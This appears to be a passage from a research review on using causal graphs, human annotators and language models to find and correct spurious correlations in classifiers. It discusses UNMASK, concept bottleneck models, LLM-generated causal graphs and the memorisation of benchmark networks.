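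In the census test with 20,000 training examples, the network's score for separating high from low earners rose from 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That gain came when software chose the threshold automatically, before anyone corrected an arrow, and the score was still 0.86 after the corrections. The corrections removed arrows that pointed into traits such as age and sex. They did not change which variables the network could use directly to predict income, so they could hardly have removed a spurious correlation from that prediction.

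The guarantee that the network obeys the graph helps only if the graph suits the task. Since the network may predict a variable only from its causes, it could not diagnose a disease from its symptoms. Russo and Toni leave to future work the question of how well experts understand and correct such graphs.

### Whether the order of examples distorts feedback

When people correct a model repeatedly, their early impressions of it could affect their later answers. A 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a model succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw early errors underestimated it. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in a task closer to correcting a real model.

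In one study, 713 people saw blurred photographs, each with a box around the region that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it was wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and the model's boxes were right 60% of the time overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. People's feedback was about equally accurate in every group, with their boxes covering 75% or 76% of the correct region. On difficult images where the model's box was wrong, the group that saw more errors early agreed with the model slightly less (19% overlap, compared with 24% in each of the other groups).

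In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. Only the first session differed between the three groups. Accuracy in the second session averaged 78% in all three, and agreement with the model did not differ significantly. Trust ratings did not depend on the order in either experiment.

Order therefore seems to be a minor problem for this kind of feedback. But the participants knew what a face looks like and that the box should surround one. An auditor who doesn't know what the fault looks like might depend more on first impressions, and the experiments did not test that.

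### What a fair test would require

To test whether causal graphs help people detect spurious correlations, researchers would need a model that relies on a planted signal and a similar model that does not. They would have to confirm this difference by intervening on the signal, as Adebayo and colleagues did. They would then randomly assign people to work with or without a causal graph and ask them an open question about what, if anything, is wrong with each model.

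Keeping the signal unknown to participants is harder with graphs than with heat maps, because a node labeled "hospital tag" reveals where to look. The comparison group should therefore receive the same list of concepts without the arrows. The graph should also come from annotators who don't know about the fault, because a perfect graph drawn by the researchers would lack the errors that real annotators make.

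False alarms matter because most of the models that auditors flag may be sound. Suppose 20 of 100 models are faulty. Auditors with a causal graph flag 70% of the faulty models and 60% of the sound ones, which makes 14 correct flags and 48 false ones. Auditors without a graph flag 50% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 10 correct flags and 8 false ones. Auditors with the graph find four more faulty models, but only 23% of their flags are correct, compared with 56% for auditors without it.

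| Study | Known fault in the model | Participants unaware of it | Compared a graph with no graph | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in one group | No | Ratings of sound models |
| Sixt and colleagues | Yes | Partly, since the questions named it | No | Yes |
| Correll and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No sound model |
| Hoque and Mueller | No | Not applicable | Yes | No |
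| D-BIAS | Bias in the data | Not established | Yes, but against a mock-up | No |

No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. Another candidate is the study of *Silva* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020), a tool that uses a causal graph to help analysts find sources of unfairness. Its user studies compared Silva with AI Fairness 360, a toolkit from IBM. But Silva also recommends what to explore and displays fairness measures differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the graph. The D-BIAS study ruled out the IBM toolkit as a comparison for a similar reason, because its different look and feel was hard to control for.

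A fair test would also need more people than the existing graph studies had. Researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who find the fault, at the usual 5% significance level.

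## Language models in place of human annotators

Recruiting human annotators is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to name concepts, label inputs, propose causal arrows and rewrite texts. *UNMASK* uses language models to find spurious correlations in text classifiers. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) has a language model produce the data for a graph of its own reasoning. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) builds a causal graph into the predictor.

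| Job | UNMASK | Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues | De Felice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming concepts | GPT-4o | The model under study | A language model |
| Labelling inputs | Code written by GPT-4o | The model under study | A model that matches images to words |
| Drawing arrows | No graph, only tests of single patterns | An algorithm | An algorithm, then a language model |
| Rewriting texts | GPT-4o | The model under study | Not needed |

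### Finding and testing shortcuts

UNMASK's main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
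2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and software merges near-duplicates.
3. Software runs the patterns on 5,000 examples, keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selects the ten best.
4. For each pattern, software checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the correct label is still the same.
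6. The pattern counts as confirmed if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

For example, an edit might change "The shop does not open on Sundays" to "The shop is closed on Sundays". Both sentences contradict "The shop opens every day", so if the edit lowers the probability a classifier assigns to contradiction, the classifier was relying on the word "not".

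| Task | Patterns tested by editing | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 8 | 0 | Not tested |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 5 | 0 | Not tested |

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for the sentence pairs and 1,695 for the comments. In MNLI, the pattern with the strongest link to a label was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed on both classifiers, but the test used only 27 edited pairs and so had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

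The same lines of code then sort the training examples into groups for retraining. BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test designed to catch classifiers that rely on overlapping words, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. On toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. These gains come from the best repair method for each task, and the method that worked best on one did poorly on the other.

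The improvement on toxic comments is weak evidence that UNMASK found the right patterns. The same repair still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to about 65% on average when the researchers replaced UNMASK's patterns with ten insults, each a single word, chosen by simple statistics.

UNMASK's own list for toxic comments also includes insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Edits that removed them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest drop for any pattern, although some of these edits also removed other patterns. Most people would agree that an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The other patterns include mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, which are much worse reasons.

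The researchers consider the zeros for film reviews a success, because words like "terrible" are legitimate evidence of a bad review. By that reasoning, UNMASK should not have confirmed the insults either. After an edit removes one word, a long review usually still contains other signs of the writer's opinion, so a small effect doesn't mean the classifier ignores the word.

### A graph of a model's own reasoning

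Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues study language models that act as classifiers. In one task, a model diagnoses the illnesses described in LIBERTy's medical posts. The researchers replace the true labels with the model's diagnoses. The model then names concepts that distinguish those diagnoses and records which diseases each concept supports in each post. For instance, a headache might support both migraine and sinusitis.

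The original posts contain too few combinations of concepts to infer a graph reliably, so the model rewrites them in chains. For example, it might remove the sensitivity to light from a post about a headache. Software keeps the new post only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. The chain continues from there for 11 rounds. An algorithm called σ-CG then infers a graph from the accumulated texts. The graph may contain loops, and its final node is the model's answer.

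Because there is no true graph to compare the result with, the researchers test whether a node's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. For Gemini-2-Flash on the disease task, the direct causes predicted the model's answer 67% of the time, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets. Across three models and three tasks, the direct causes' advantage in predicting the model's answer was between 2 and 8 percentage points. They ranked among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of tests, compared with about 12% expected by chance. The graph also stopped changing as the chains grew longer.

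These checks show that the graph is informative, but they are weak evidence that its arrows are correct. A concept can predict an answer without causing it, as grass did for the cow model that did not use the background. The concept labels also make prediction easier, because they already record which answers each concept supports, according to the model. A more direct check would change one concept and test whether the answer changes only when the graph has a path between them.

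The method also depends on which concepts the model lists. If a model relied on the length of a post but never listed length as a concept, the graph would have no node for it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's labels and rewrites can carry over into the graph, and suggest human audits or agreement between several models as safeguards.

### A causal graph inside the predictor

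A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from an image, then predicts the label from those concepts. The usual design treats every concept as a direct cause of the label. If the label is lung cancer and the concepts include smoking and coughing, this design would wrongly imply that treating the cough reduces the risk of cancer. De Felice and colleagues instead arrange the concepts in a causal graph, and their model predicts each concept from its direct causes.

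Experts can supply the graph, but the researchers also automate the process. A causal discovery algorithm finds links in the data and leaves a link undirected if the data can't determine its direction. The researchers then ask a language model, which has access to relevant documents, about each undirected link ten times. They direct or delete the link based on the most common answer.

| Network | True arrows | Wrong edges after the algorithm | Wrong edges after the language model |
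|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped a great deal on the two smallest networks and very little on the others.

A wrong graph may not make the predictions less accurate. The model scored about as well with the inferred graph as with the true one, and the researchers prove that it can approximate any function whatever its graph. This is because the network calculates the weight of each arrow from the image, so information that the graph leaves out can still reach the prediction. People therefore can't detect a wrong graph by measuring accuracy. The error matters when a user corrects a concept, because the correction then spreads to the wrong concepts or misses the right ones.

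A correct graph doesn't guarantee that the network ignores a spurious correlation either. In one experiment, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and all the odd digits in the training images were green. The discovery algorithm linked colour to the answer, and the language model correctly removed the link. But the part of the network that processes the image had still learnt to use colour, so the network failed when the researchers reversed the colours. The graph helped only when the network was given which digit each image showed. Accuracy then rose to about 90%, a larger gain than for any other model tested.

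Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, also build small text classifiers around a graph, and a language model does all the annotation. The model lists the concepts and their dependencies and labels a sample of texts, then software deletes dependencies that the labels don't support. Because the same model produces both the dependencies and the labels, a mistaken association could appear in both and survive.

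### Comparisons with graphs that people drew

The most direct comparison comes from psychotherapy. In *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians each drew a graph of what caused a patient's problems, based on the transcript of a first session. Llama-3 8B, a small language model, produced a third graph for each of the 46 transcripts. On a scale of structural similarity from 0 to 1, the model's graphs scored 0.38 and 0.43 against the two sets of clinicians' graphs, which scored 0.45 against each other.

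The researchers conclude from the average score that the model falls within the range of human disagreement. For half of the transcripts, the model's graphs were more similar to each clinician's than the clinicians' were to each other, but for the other half they were clearly less similar (0.36 and 0.40, compared with 0.53). The measure also compares general features, such as how many links each node has, so two graphs can score well even if they link different things.

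The model drew denser graphs than the clinicians, averaging 1.06 triangles of linked factors per graph, compared with 0.40 and 0.14. Gupta and colleagues asked the model about one pair of factors at a time, the format in which crowds also accepted too many links.

Language models look more accurate when people are simply asked whether they approve of the causal links a model proposes. For *C²DLM* (2025), two raters with science or engineering degrees checked 311 causal claims from graphs that a language model had generated, and judged about 93% of them correct. But Berenberg and Bagrow's workers also approved of most links they were shown, including ones that nobody had drawn.

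### Textbook graphs that models have memorised

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues proposed asking a language model about every pair of variables. Many later studies reported that language models drew better causal graphs than algorithms that use data, but most of those studies used public networks such as Asia, which were probably in the models' training data.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model for memorisation. Given only the name "Alarm", the model listed all 37 of that network's variables, which it could not have worked out from medical knowledge. It also reproduced every arrow in Asia when given the network's name and variables, though medical knowledge could explain that result, since arrows such as the one from smoking to lung cancer are obvious. In a similar test in *Dynamic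 Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced Asia almost perfectly from its name, omitting one variable, but returned nothing for Alarm.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had published after the language model's training data ended. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. A language model that explored the graph step by step scored 0.93 on Asia. The table shows the best result of each type on the new graphs.

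| Expert graph | Language model alone | Data alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Asking about one pair at a time worked badly. On the Alzheimer's graph, only 17% of the arrows drawn that way were right, compared with 69% for the step-by-step method.

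Memorisation is probably not the only reason for the lower scores. The Alzheimer's graph keeps each arrow that at least two of five experts drew. The experts disagreed considerably, so a single expert might not score much higher than the language model. The models in these tests are also several generations old.

*CauTion* (2026) reports that several methods in which a language model produces the whole graph do well on small networks but much worse on large ones. Its own method, which consults a language model selectively and otherwise relies on agreement between algorithms, also did well on a newly invented 15-variable network that no model could have memorised.

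Some evidence suggests that memorisation matters less when a language model only supplements the data. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), the benefit of adding a language model was unrelated to how recognisable the network was. The researchers treat this as inconclusive because another language model had judged recognisability. The two findings are compatible, since a model can score near-perfectly on Asia from memory and still supply useful knowledge about the direction of arrows in other networks.

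### Whether people are still needed

The main argument for replacing human annotators is cost. One run of UNMASK on the sentence pairs cost $9.54 in language model fees, or about $1.06 for each of the nine shortcuts it confirmed on BERT. The crowd in *Spuriosity Rankings* cost about $4.10 per finding, although it worked on images and that price did not include testing the model. The automated work also seems fairly accurate. A human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label.

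UNMASK still needed comments that people had labelled by demographic group to measure whether the repair had worked. The language model had also missed two of the eight groups in those labels, "male" and "female".

A language model learns from human writing, so it may share the associations it is supposed to judge. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often memorise frequently stated causal relations instead of generalising. Asking the same model ten times, as De Felice and colleagues did, removes random errors but keeps consistent ones, just as asking more people does not correct a misconception they share. UNMASK reduces this risk by using two models from different companies, but both may have learnt the same associations from similar texts. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies tested whether a language model overlooks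 a spurious correlation that it relies on itself.

People may also scrutinize a graph too little if it seems plausible. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that people may find explanations that match their beliefs easier to understand, and that this leads to bias if it affects which explanations they choose. Lin and colleagues suggest adding language models to a crowd of contributors while keeping people involved.

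UNMASK's list of insults is the clearest evidence that some human judgement is necessary. Whether "idiot" is a good reason to call a comment toxic depends on what the filter is for, and no test of the classifier can settle that. But a person could read the ten final patterns and cross out the insults in a minute or two.

Human knowledge of how a particular dataset was made is harder to replace with a language model. For example, if nobody has written down why technicians at one hospital place the metal token where they do on an X-ray, the model has no text from which to learn the reason.
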